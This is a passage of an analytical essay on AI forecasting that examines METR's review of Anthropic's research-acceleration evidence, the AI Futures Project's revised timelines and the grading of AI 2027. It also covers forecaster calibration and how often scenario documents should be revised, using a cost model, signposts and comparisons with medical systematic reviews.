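The uncertainty matters for judging whether Anthropic has crossed the early warning threshold it set for AI-driven acceleration of research. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who also works at METR, concluded after reading the main report that Anthropic had probably crossed it.

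### The AI Futures Project's forecast five days later

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast. They said they wanted to release it quickly because the topic was urgent, and warned that it might contain "some errors in the modeling", though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

They first had to convert METR's findings into an estimate of how much AI alone was speeding up progress, and arrived at 1.7 times. A rough way to reproduce this is to treat a doubling of speed as 80% due to AI on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. The same method converts METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into about 1.2 to 2.4, and the figure for all developers into 1.3. In the group's reconstruction of *AI 2027*, progress reaches 1.7 times its old speed in about April 2027, so they concluded that reality was five months ahead of the scenario.

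The new forecast concerns the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone beyond the Automated Coder. This milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029, and the other authors had expected it later. All the authors now thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

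| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, restricted to a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

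The earliest date comes from a questionable procedure. The authors kept their August model and looked only at the simulations that matched the new figure. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, so fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations would have had one. Those few depend on unusual combinations of inputs, which the authors had less reason to examine when they seemed so unlikely. The authors also tried to work out why the model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusions before publishing.

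Restricting the model in this way treats 1.7 as if METR had measured it exactly. To see how much this could matter, suppose a forecaster's median for the speed-up was 1.25, with a 4% chance that it was above 1.7. If the forecaster treats the range of 1.2 to 2.4 as an 80% interval and combines the two on a logarithmic scale, the new estimate is about 1.4. If the forecaster decides the old model was overconfident and doubles its uncertainty, the estimate rises to about 1.5. The median of 1.25 is only an illustration, but any forecaster who still gives the old model some weight should end up below 1.7. The paper doesn't simply adopt the February date, and most of its other methods point to the second half of 2027, but those methods also extrapolate from recent and uncertain data.

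### Corrections after publication

Other people began to check the new conclusions only after the forecast was published. On 18 November, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* that timelines should shorten, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

Four days later, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) withdrew support for a view they had recently endorsed. Tadepalli had reviewed METR's report in eight hours and largely confirmed it, but then found several problems. METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. If experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be about 1.24 times faster without any additional help from AI. A company whose researchers become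 more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, so this explanation is quite likely to be at least partly right.

Tadepalli also doubted the reports of how much AI helps Anthropic's staff. In informal polls, employees had used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster AI made their work, and by October the figure had reached 12 times. Tadepalli's first review had used a more cautious figure of 7 times, but in the model behind that review, a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI asked about the advantage over GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than over no AI. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is probably higher than the survey implies.

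METR had itself criticised this kind of evidence in May. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little information about risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence, but some commentators on its report relied on them more heavily.

An ordinary expert review might have caught the point about experimental compute, since one outside reader found it within 17 days. It could not have settled how much of the acceleration was due to AI, because the reviewers, like everyone else, would not have seen the redacted evidence.

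### Speed or review

The AI Futures Project had a good reason to hurry. If the superhuman AI researcher really had an even chance of arriving by February 2027, a two-week review would have used up a seventh of the roughly three months left before then. The authors wanted companies and governments to slow AI development, and a forecast that came too late would have been useless for that. They also published on a blog, where readers could respond quickly and the authors could correct mistakes.

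People often act on the first version. 凤凰网 reported the new dates on 12 November, ten days before Tadepalli's objections appeared, though it did explain that the 80% figure was a guess and that the public had little evidence for it. A government department that downloads a set of scenarios and uses it for two years may never see a later correction.

People also tend to give vivid events more weight than the information in them deserves. METR's report was dramatic partly because outsiders had been inside a leading AI company, but some of its content was already public. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic had already published an estimate that AECI scores were rising about 1.7 times faster than before, and METR's newer data from internal models raised this to 1.9. Forecasters who changed their minds completely in November had either given too little weight to the earlier figure or were giving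 too much to the new one. Mowshowitz thinks many of them were correcting an earlier mistake, which is a fair defence of a large revision. Scenario authors can ask themselves whether they would have made the same change if the evidence had arrived gradually over six months.

For most scenario exercises, a short review of only the new material is a good compromise. If AI capabilities double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, during five months of revision, but by only about 9% during a two-week review. CFG could have sent the new Take-off ending and the assumptions it affected to three or four of its 20 experts and asked for comments within two weeks. With a cutoff in April and publication in July, this need not have delayed publication.

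### What a late addition should disclose

Authors who skip even a short review can still tell readers what they skipped. A disclosure should cover:

- what happened and when, when the authors changed the text, and which passages they changed;
- who checked the new material, and whether they checked the evidence, the calculations or only the wording;
- which related parts of the document the authors have not updated;
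- how much the conclusion depends on evidence that readers cannot see;
- where to find the previous version.

A short note is enough to explain how far a result has been reviewed. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much coding agents were helping Anthropic's researchers. The post opened by saying that the conclusion was Kwa's own and that others at METR disagreed. It added that Claude had checked the maths but no second person had. Those two sentences help a reader judge how far to trust the result more than a general warning about possible errors would.

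METR was also unusually open about its process in its November report. The report included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

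CFG already had most of the information it needed for a short note at the start of the new ending. It could have said there that it revised the ending in spring 2025 in response to DeepSeek's January release, that the experts had discussed an earlier version in November, and that nobody had yet reviewed the new version in a structured session. Readers who hadn't read CFG's separate account of its method would then have known to treat that ending with more caution.

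## How a published scenario is checked against events

Readers can check a published scenario against events only if it makes specific claims. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said their goal in *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, and they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. The scenario gives dated figures for test scores, revenue, company valuations and computing power, so it is unusually easy to grade. The AI Futures Project published a full grading in February 2026 and another in August.

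### Calculating a pace multiplier

In the procedure Lifland and Kokotajlo describe, forecasters write a detailed scenario, wait a while, and check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecasters estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, then adjust the pace they expect for the remaining years by the same proportion.

The pace multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For a single claim, one can define it as

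m = (actual value − starting value) / (predicted value − starting value)

SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 real programming problems from GitHub. The best score was 72% at the start, and *AI 2027* predicted that it would rise 13 points to 85% by mid-2025. It rose 2.5 points, to 74.5%. The multiplier, which is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain, is therefore 2.5/13, or about 0.19.

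Subtracting the starting value is important. Without that step, the grade would be 74.5 divided by 85, or 0.88, which looks good even though models that hadn't improved at all would have scored 0.85.

Other reasonable definitions of the multiplier give similar results here. On the log-odds scale, which corrects for the way scores flatten near the maximum, the multiplier is 0.16. Comparing times instead of scores gives 0.23. The best score by the end of 2025, nine months after publication, was 80.9%. Scores in the scenario passed that level after about two months, if they rose evenly from early April to the end of June.

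Comparing how long growth took works well for company valuations, which can grow by large factors. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025 in the scenario and in October in reality. The increase took two or three months in the scenario and about six in reality, so it happened at 0.33 to 0.5 times the predicted pace. Lifland later gave the official grade as 44% in a reply to a critical article in the newsletter Second Thoughts.

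The rest of the scenario can be rescaled by dividing its timings by the pace multiplier, m. An event that *AI 2027* places T months after publication should arrive after T/m months. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period shifts to 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At the updated figure of 75%, it shifts to August 2027 to December 2028.

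This calculation assumes that reality will stay slower than the scenario by the same factor. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't fully believe that in February, because they expected growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow. Allowing for this slowdown moved their 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, a change of up to a year.

### How the choice of method changes the grade

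| Grading | Real pace compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| February 2026, averaged by category | 58% to 66% |
| February 2026, mean of individual claims | 75% |
| February 2026, median of individual claims | 84% |
| July 2026, preliminary update | About 75% |
| August 2026, with older predictions dropped | 70% to 90% |

The headline figure in February was 65%, based on evidence up to the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. Compute was growing mostly on schedule, so counting each prediction equally raises the average. Averaging by category gave a lower grade, but they sensibly preferred it because they can directly observe what AI can do, and most of their uncertainty is about how capable a given amount of compute makes AI.

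OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Valuations were behind the scenario in February but had roughly caught up by the spring, when the leading companies were worth close to the $1 trillion that *AI 2027* gives for April 2026. A grade for valuation therefore rose from 44% to about 100% in a few months, which suggests that it was never very informative about the speed of AI progress.

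In August, Lifland and colleagues removed older predictions from the grading, in particular the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. Dropping claims about mid-2025 is reasonable when measuring how fast AI is progressing a year later, but it also removed the SWE-bench prediction, one of the worst misses, which raises the average even if nothing else has changed. If that prediction's multiplier was 0.19 and the mean of the 15 claims was 0.75, the mean of the other 14 is 0.79. Removing the compute predictions probably lowered the average, since most of them had been on schedule. The rise from 65% in February to 70–90% in August therefore reflects both faster progress and a different set of claims, and a reader can't easily separate the two.

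The grade for AI research speed-up depends mostly on the starting value. In February this grade was 17%, by far the lowest. According to the article in Second Thoughts, this was the most important part of the forecast, since the later events of *AI 2027* depend on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo replied that the speed-up had grown at about the expected pace but had been lower than forecast throughout. When the group wrote the scenario, it had not seen a METR trial in which experienced developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. It later lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, and its estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

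The multiplier can depend heavily on the starting value, as some invented figures show. Suppose a scenario has AI research speeding up from 1.10 times its normal pace to 1.30 times, and the real figure at the end is 1.13. With the original starting value, real growth was 0.03 against a predicted 0.20, so the multiplier is 0.15. If the forecasters later decide that the true starting value was 1.02, real growth was 0.11 and the multiplier is 0.55. The first multiplier is better for judging how far reality is behind schedule, and the second for judging how fast it is moving.

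By November, research speed-up no longer seemed to lag, since the group's new estimate of 1.7 was five months ahead of its reconstruction of the scenario. That result also depends on the benchmark. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that *AI 2027* shows a speed-up of 1.9 in AI software research by the end of 2026, and by that benchmark 1.7 in November is roughly on schedule. The two benchmarks may well be compatible, because software research is only one source of AI progress, but the five-month lead is less precise than it sounds.

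### The misdrawn time horizon graph

*AI 2027* included a graph of how AI's 80% time horizon on coding tasks would grow. The growth accelerated because, according to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier. In April 2025, two members of the team, Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, pointed out publicly that new METR results matched this curve, though Kokotajlo said it was "way too early to call".

Two months later, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, showed that the curve did not come from the group's forecasting model. The model made each doubling 10% easier, the graph's caption said 15%, and the curve matched neither figure. On the graph, the doubling from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half and the next took about a year, a drop of far more than 15%. The first version of the graph also left out METR's two earliest data points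 and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model.

The AI Futures Project itself found the cause of the odd shape some time after the critique. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that a bug in the code made each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the time horizon. The difference is large because doubling a number's logarithm squares the number. If the horizon is measured in minutes, two ordinary doublings take it from 4 to 16, while two doublings of its logarithm take it from 4 to 256.

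The published curve therefore rose too quickly in 2025, although it ended up in a similar place at the start of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade the time horizon prediction against either of two curves, using the same METR data. Real progress was at 0.66 of the pace predicted by the published curve, and at 1.04 of the pace predicted by a central run of the model, chosen from those that reach full coding automation in March 2027.

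Lifland and Kokotajlo were right to report both figures. The argument for 0.66 is that people should be graded on what they published, and the argument for 1.04 is that the model was also public and better represented what the group believed. The group adds that its mistake understated its case in April 2025, because the new METR results would have been above the model's central run. That seems correct, but it also means that the forecast's apparent success in April came from matching a curve drawn by mistake.

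Outside criticism led to much more than a corrected graph. The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Fixing those and a few smaller ones moved the median in one of the group's models from August 2027 to November 2029.

titotal's article also contains a warning about what any good grade can prove. It fits two different curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters, and the fits are almost equally good. By 2030 one of them gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A scenario can thus match events closely for a year or two and still be badly wrong about what comes next. This is a particular problem for *AI 2027*, in which progress is fast but fairly continuous until early 2027 and then accelerates sharply. The grades so far cover the first part of the story, and a high mark there is only weak evidence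 for the second.

### Whether forecasters expect too much or too little

A single scenario can be too fast or too slow by luck, so it helps to check forecasts from larger groups. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most participants came through social media and a newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

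The table applies the pace multiplier to the median forecasts. A value above 1 means AI moved faster than the group expected. For revenue, the multiplier compares growth on a logarithmic scale.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
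| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 1.5 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the group's forecast was clearly too high. Some participants had reasoned that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. The group's forecast for Cybench was too low, partly because they thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. The forecast for RE-Bench was close, but that result is less certain than it looks because it covers only five of the seven tasks and the evaluators had not tested some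 of the strongest models.

The biggest surprise was revenue, which reached $30.4 billion, almost twice the forecast. The survey gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual result. The outdated starting figure therefore explains some of the error, but most of it came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year.

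Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average squared error of the forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the 30% forecast is interesting because many people had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with biological weapons.

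The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has found larger errors in the same direction. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, it asked 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in predicting world events, whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. When the institute scored the tournament's early questions that year, it found that both groups had also underestimated AI scores on several benchmarks.

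In the institute's 2025 study of biological risk, most of the biosecurity experts and superforecasters expected language models to match a top team of virologists at solving practical laboratory problems after 2030. Tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by the spring of 2025. The experts had also estimated that this ability would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. They meant the higher figure as a warning about the next decade, but it may already have applied when the study was published.

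The institute now surveys the same people repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In October, panel member Todd (2026) compared several of the panel's forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025, Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most of the panel's. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025, so the forecast went out of date in about four months. By September 2026, the best score was 94%. Most of the panel expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

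The largest error was in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had also got this wrong, giving it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

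According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Those who were too optimistic were mainly the leaders of AI companies, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Todd gives two reasons for these mistakes, and both probably apply to other forecasters. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, although it is comparable to a later jump from 10% to 20%.

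The first reason is also a reason not to read too much into the pattern. If progress had returned to its slower trend in 2025, the same cautious forecasts would have looked accurate. Scores on mathematics, programming and computer use all rose partly because of the same improvements in AI, so ten forecasts that were too low represent far fewer than ten separate mistakes. A forecaster who now moves every date earlier is assuming that progress will again be faster than expected.

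Forecasts of how society would react erred in the other direction, by expecting too much. The AI Digest participants expected public concern to grow much faster than it did, and Lifland and colleagues call public salience the biggest error in *AI 2027*. They wonder whether they chose a bad measure, because AI seems much more prominent than a year ago but the survey they used shows no change. They may be right, but a forecaster who changes the measure after a miss needs to say so, as they did. But Todd and most of the LEAP panel correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

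Good short-term forecasts also don't show who is right about the longer term. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Two people can agree on AI's test scores next year and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

### When authors grade themselves

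Authors who grade their own scenario have a conflict of interest. They decide which claims are specific enough to grade, how to weigh them, and whether a vague claim came true. In *AI 2027*, the conflict matters most for the qualitative predictions, which Lifland and Kokotajlo judged to be mostly on pace.

Some of those judgements look generous. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that bioweapon capabilities "seem on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to higher levels of precaution. A reader replied under the AI Futures Project's post that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the higher level, which is much weaker than saying the model was dangerous. Another reader noticed that the grading didn't mention the delay between a company having a model internally and releasing it. In *AI 2027* the leading company seems to keep a strong model to itself for months,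 while in early 2026 the delay appeared to be about a month. One of the authors agreed and admitted forgetting to mention it. Other predictions were too easy to count for much. A passage about training models to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario came out, as Lifland and Kokotajlo admit.

But they also graded themselves strictly in places. They kept the 17% for research speed-up, although they could have defended a higher figure, and their preferred way of averaging gave the lowest overall grade. They noted that the leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the scenario had put the others three to nine months behind the leader. In August they called the whole middle of 2026 "more of a miss", because China had not merged its AI projects into the single national effort that the scenario describes. They also published a spreadsheet with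 each prediction and its outcome, so anyone who disagrees with their choices can redo the grading.

Outside scorecards are a better safeguard against authors grading themselves too generously than the authors' good intentions. Johannes Haus, a consultant, runs an independent tracker that breaks *AI 2027* into 66 testable hypotheses, compared with the 15 quantitative predictions in the February grading. Until a few weeks before December, Haus estimated that events were moving at about 70% of the scenario's pace, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. That is the bottom of the group's own range of 70% to 90%. Both gradings found *AI 2027* somewhat too fast, and the authors don't seem to have flattered themselves by much.

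MIT Technology Review also checked *AI 2027* and found it largely right about revenue, global power use for AI, spending on data centres, and AI's abilities in coding and hacking. The scenario did worse on the world outside the companies. It predicted a 30% rise in the stock market and a protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington, and neither had happened. The AI Digest survey showed the same split between technical progress and social effects.

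Outside graders can reach different results from similar facts, depending on how they choose to measure them. MIT Technology Review compared a projection of $35 billion in revenue for the leading company in 2026 with Anthropic's revenue, which had nearly reached that figure by October. Todd compared a projected annualised revenue of $38 billion in September with about $65 billion for Anthropic. The first comparison probably uses revenue earned so far in the year, and the second probably multiplies the current monthly revenue by twelve. Both show that the scenario was too low, but the gap looks much bigger in the second.

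Some assessments also appear independent but are not. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but partly by citing the AI Futures Project's own figure of 70% to 90%. Todd, the AI Futures Project and Haus therefore count as two independent assessments in agreement, not three.

Outsiders can check revenue and the scores of released models fairly easily, but the speed of research inside a company is harder to check, as the redactions in METR's November report showed. Newsroom America reports MIT Technology Review's concern that companies may stop releasing their best models if these become more valuable as internal tools than as products. Outsiders could then no longer check the part of *AI 2027* that matters most, and they might wrongly conclude from the models they can see that progress had slowed.

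## When a projection should be revised

A poor grade doesn't automatically justify a new edition. Authors who find that events are moving at 70% of their scenario's pace can rewrite it at once, wait for the next planned edition, or leave it alone if readers would reach the same conclusions anyway. The decision is easier if they have already chosen to revise on a fixed schedule or when a specified trigger occurs.

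A schedule lets the team plan its staffing and lets readers know when to expect the next version, but important events rarely coincide with it. Suppose that developments big enough to change the scenarios arrive at random, once a year on average. If a team revises every six months, nothing important will have happened in about 61% of those periods. When something does happen, readers will wait three months on average for the new edition. A team that revises only after such a development, and needs a month to do it, publishes half as often, and its readers wait one month instead of three.

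The triggered team does better on both counts, but only if it notices the development. It has to pay someone to watch, and it can easily miss a change that is gradual or that it didn't anticipate. Most teams should probably set triggers for early revisions and a deadline for revising even if nothing triggers one. The AI Futures Project does roughly this, with updates about once a quarter and a hurried one in November after METR's report on Anthropic.

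### How often to revise

A simple cost model gives a starting point for the schedule. A revision costs c, and the loss to readers from using an old document grows steadily with its age, so that a document a months old costs them ka a month. Over T months those losses add up to kT²/2. The average monthly cost of revising and of being out of date is then

c/T + kT/2

which is smallest when

T = √(2c/k)

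Managers use a formula of the same form to decide how often to reorder stock. If a revision takes 54 days of staff time, and readers misdirect 3 days of work a month for each month of the document's age, the interval that minimizes the total time lost is √(2 × 54/3), or 6 months. If the subject changes four times as fast, k rises to 12, but the interval only halves, to 3 months, because the formula takes a square root.

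| Interval between revisions | Cost per month if k = 3 | Cost per month if k = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22.5 days | 36 days |
| 6 months | 18 days | 45 days |
| 12 months | 22.5 days | 76.5 days |
| 24 months | 38 days | 146 days |

Nobody can measure c and k precisely, but rough estimates are usually enough, because an interval twice or half as long as the best one adds only 25% to the cost. Larger errors add much more. A team that publishes every two years because its subject used to change slowly would incur about four times the minimum cost if k had risen to 12.

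A full scenario exercise takes far more than 54 days. If it took 864 days, 16 times as many, the best interval would be two years when k is 3 and one year when k is 12. A long gap between editions can therefore be reasonable for such a lengthy exercise, though it also gives the authors a reason to look for quicker ways of revising.

The model assumes that a document is fully up to date when it comes out. If its evidence is already L months old, readers lose an extra kL days every month, however often the team revises. The evidence in GO-Science's 2026 set was four months old at publication. If k is 3, that would add 12 days a month to the model's other losses, which total at least 18. A team in that position might gain more by publishing sooner after gathering its evidence than by revising more often.

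The most important thing the model leaves out is readers' need for a stable reference. A department that has spent months testing a plan against five scenarios has to recheck that work when the scenarios change, and two departments using different editions can't easily compare results. The extra time readers spend can be included in c, but the loss of comparability is harder to count. If 100 readers each spend half a day finding out what is new, c rises from 54 to 104 and the best interval from 6 months to a little over 8.

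The model also assumes that every revision is an improvement, although a hurried one can add mistakes, and that losses grow smoothly. The main argument for triggers is that no fixed interval deals well with a sudden event such as DeepSeek's release.

### Signposts and triggers

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a method for finding the assumptions worth watching. *Assumption-based planning* (Dewar, 1993), a report for the US Army, called it a planning tool "for very uncertain times". RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's later book, explains that unwelcome surprises often come from a failed assumption that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making.

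The method in Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* has five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind a plan.
2. Pick out the ones that are both load-bearing, meaning that the plan fails without them, and vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could break them.
3. Choose signposts for these assumptions, which are observable signs that one of them is starting to fail.
4. Find shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
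5. Find hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

The second step keeps the work manageable because few of the hundreds of assumptions in a set of AI scenarios are both essential and in doubt. One that is not in doubt, for example, is that electricity will still be available in 2030. Dewar designed the method to test existing plans, so a team can apply it to scenarios it has already published.

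A signpost is something to watch, and a trigger is the value at which people must act. Without a trigger, a team can watch an assumption fail for months while it debates whether the evidence is strong enough. The table gives an invented example for a set of scenarios about AI and cybersecurity. In the table, a closed model is one whose developer doesn't let the public download it.

| Element | Example |
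|---|---|
| Assumption | The best open-weight models stay at least four months behind the best closed ones, so defenders have time to fix the weaknesses that a new closed model can find |
| Indicator | Each time an open-weight model sets a new record for its kind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the number of months since a closed model first reached that score |
| Threshold | Less than five months for two record-setting models in a row |
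| Action | Attach a dated warning to the affected scenarios within a week; rewrite them within six weeks and have three outside experts review the changes |
| Owner | The head of the foresight team, who checks the index on the first working day of each month and has a named deputy |

The threshold is five months rather than four so that the warning comes before the assumption has failed. The rule requires two models in a row because any single reading could be wrong. If six open-weight models set records in a year, and each has a 10% chance of falsely crossing the threshold because of measurement error, the chance of at least one false alarm is 47%. Requiring two in a row cuts this to about 5%, as long as the errors are independent, but it delays the warning by about two months while the team waits for the second model.

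This indicator counts from the date when a closed model first appears on the index, so if companies wait longer to release their best models, open-weight models will seem to be catching up even if they aren't. A second signpost, such as the time between training a model and releasing it, would help to catch this. Before adopting any trigger, the team can test it on the past two years of data. It is too sensitive if it would have gone off every month, and probably not sensitive enough if it would have missed DeepSeek.

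The last two steps of Dewar's method also apply to this example. As a shaping action, the government could ask developers of open-weight models to test them for hacking ability before release. It could hedge by giving defenders of hospitals and power grids early access to the best closed models.

### The Key Updates to the International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the first of the report's interim updates, explains that the field can change significantly within months or even weeks. When the report's first edition came out in January 2025, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were new, and their implications were uncertain. By October, when the update was published, millions of people used them daily, according to Transformer.

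The first Key Update covered only the subjects that had changed most: AI capabilities and what they meant for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and for people's ability to oversee AI. It came nearly nine months after the chair's note on o3. It reported, for example, that the best 50% time horizon had risen in a year from 18 minutes to over two hours, and that three leading developers had added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their new models might help someone make biological weapons.

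*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November, covers safeguards and risk management. It found that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and that attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' defences about half the time. It also put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, with the gap shrinking. A team with a trigger like the one above could have used that finding immediately.

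The updates had less review than a full edition. An advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD gave technical feedback on both updates. The acknowledgements name five outside commenters for the first update and three for the second. The real number was probably higher, at least for the first, because the Australian Government's *First key update* (2025) credits four Australian organisations that the acknowledgements don't mention. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the full edition published in February 2026, describes two stages of review. Subject experts commented on early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups reviewed a combined draft. Its acknowledgements list 18 companies and dozens of individuals.

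Each update covered only a few subjects, so the reviewers didn't have to reconsider the whole report, which made this lighter review easier to defend. But an update therefore couldn't revise every part of the report that the news affected. The second update, for example, didn't cover society's ability to withstand harm from AI, which was left to the 2026 edition.

Even the updates contained some figures that looked out of date. The first update gave the best models' score on SWE-bench Verified as "over 60%", when a developer had already reported 74.5%. The lower figure came from Epoch AI's data, so the two may not be comparable, but a reader relying on the update would have underestimated what AI could do in October.

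The timing was uneven too. Readers waited eight and a half months for the first update, then received another six weeks later and a full edition ten weeks after that. There doesn't seem to have been another Key Update since. The Australian Government's page still listed two when it was last changed in June 2026, and by early December ten months had passed since the full edition, longer than the wait for the first update. In the cost model, evenly spaced revisions always lead to a smaller total loss than the same number bunched together, because the loss grows with age. The team may have had good reasons for its timing, including a summit in India in February 2026, and it never promised a fixed interval. But it is hard to see why a year's wait would be acceptable in 2026 if it was too long in 2025.

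### How long medical reviews last

Medicine has better data on how quickly a summary of evidence goes out of date. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 systematic reviews published from 1995 to 2005. Each combined the results of clinical trials of a drug, device or procedure. The researchers looked for later trials that would have changed a review's conclusions.

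*Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* lists criteria that work like triggers. A review counted as out of date if, for example, new trials changed whether a main result was statistically significant, or changed the size of the effect by at least half. New information about harm could also make a review out of date.

The median review stayed current for 5.5 years, but 7% were already out of date when published, and 23% were out of date within two years. In each of those two years, roughly 9% of the reviews that were still current went out of date. Cochrane, which publishes many such reviews, used to have a policy of updating them every two years or explaining why not. By these figures, about three-quarters of the reviews in the study would not have needed a change at that point, while the 7% that were out of date at publication would have misled doctors for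 the full two years.

AI projections almost certainly go out of date sooner, though nobody has measured this in the same way. GO-Science's 2023 scenarios had an 18-month delay between evidence and publication. If the median set of scenarios lasted one year, and the risk of going out of date were constant, about 65% of sets with that delay would be out of date before anyone read them.

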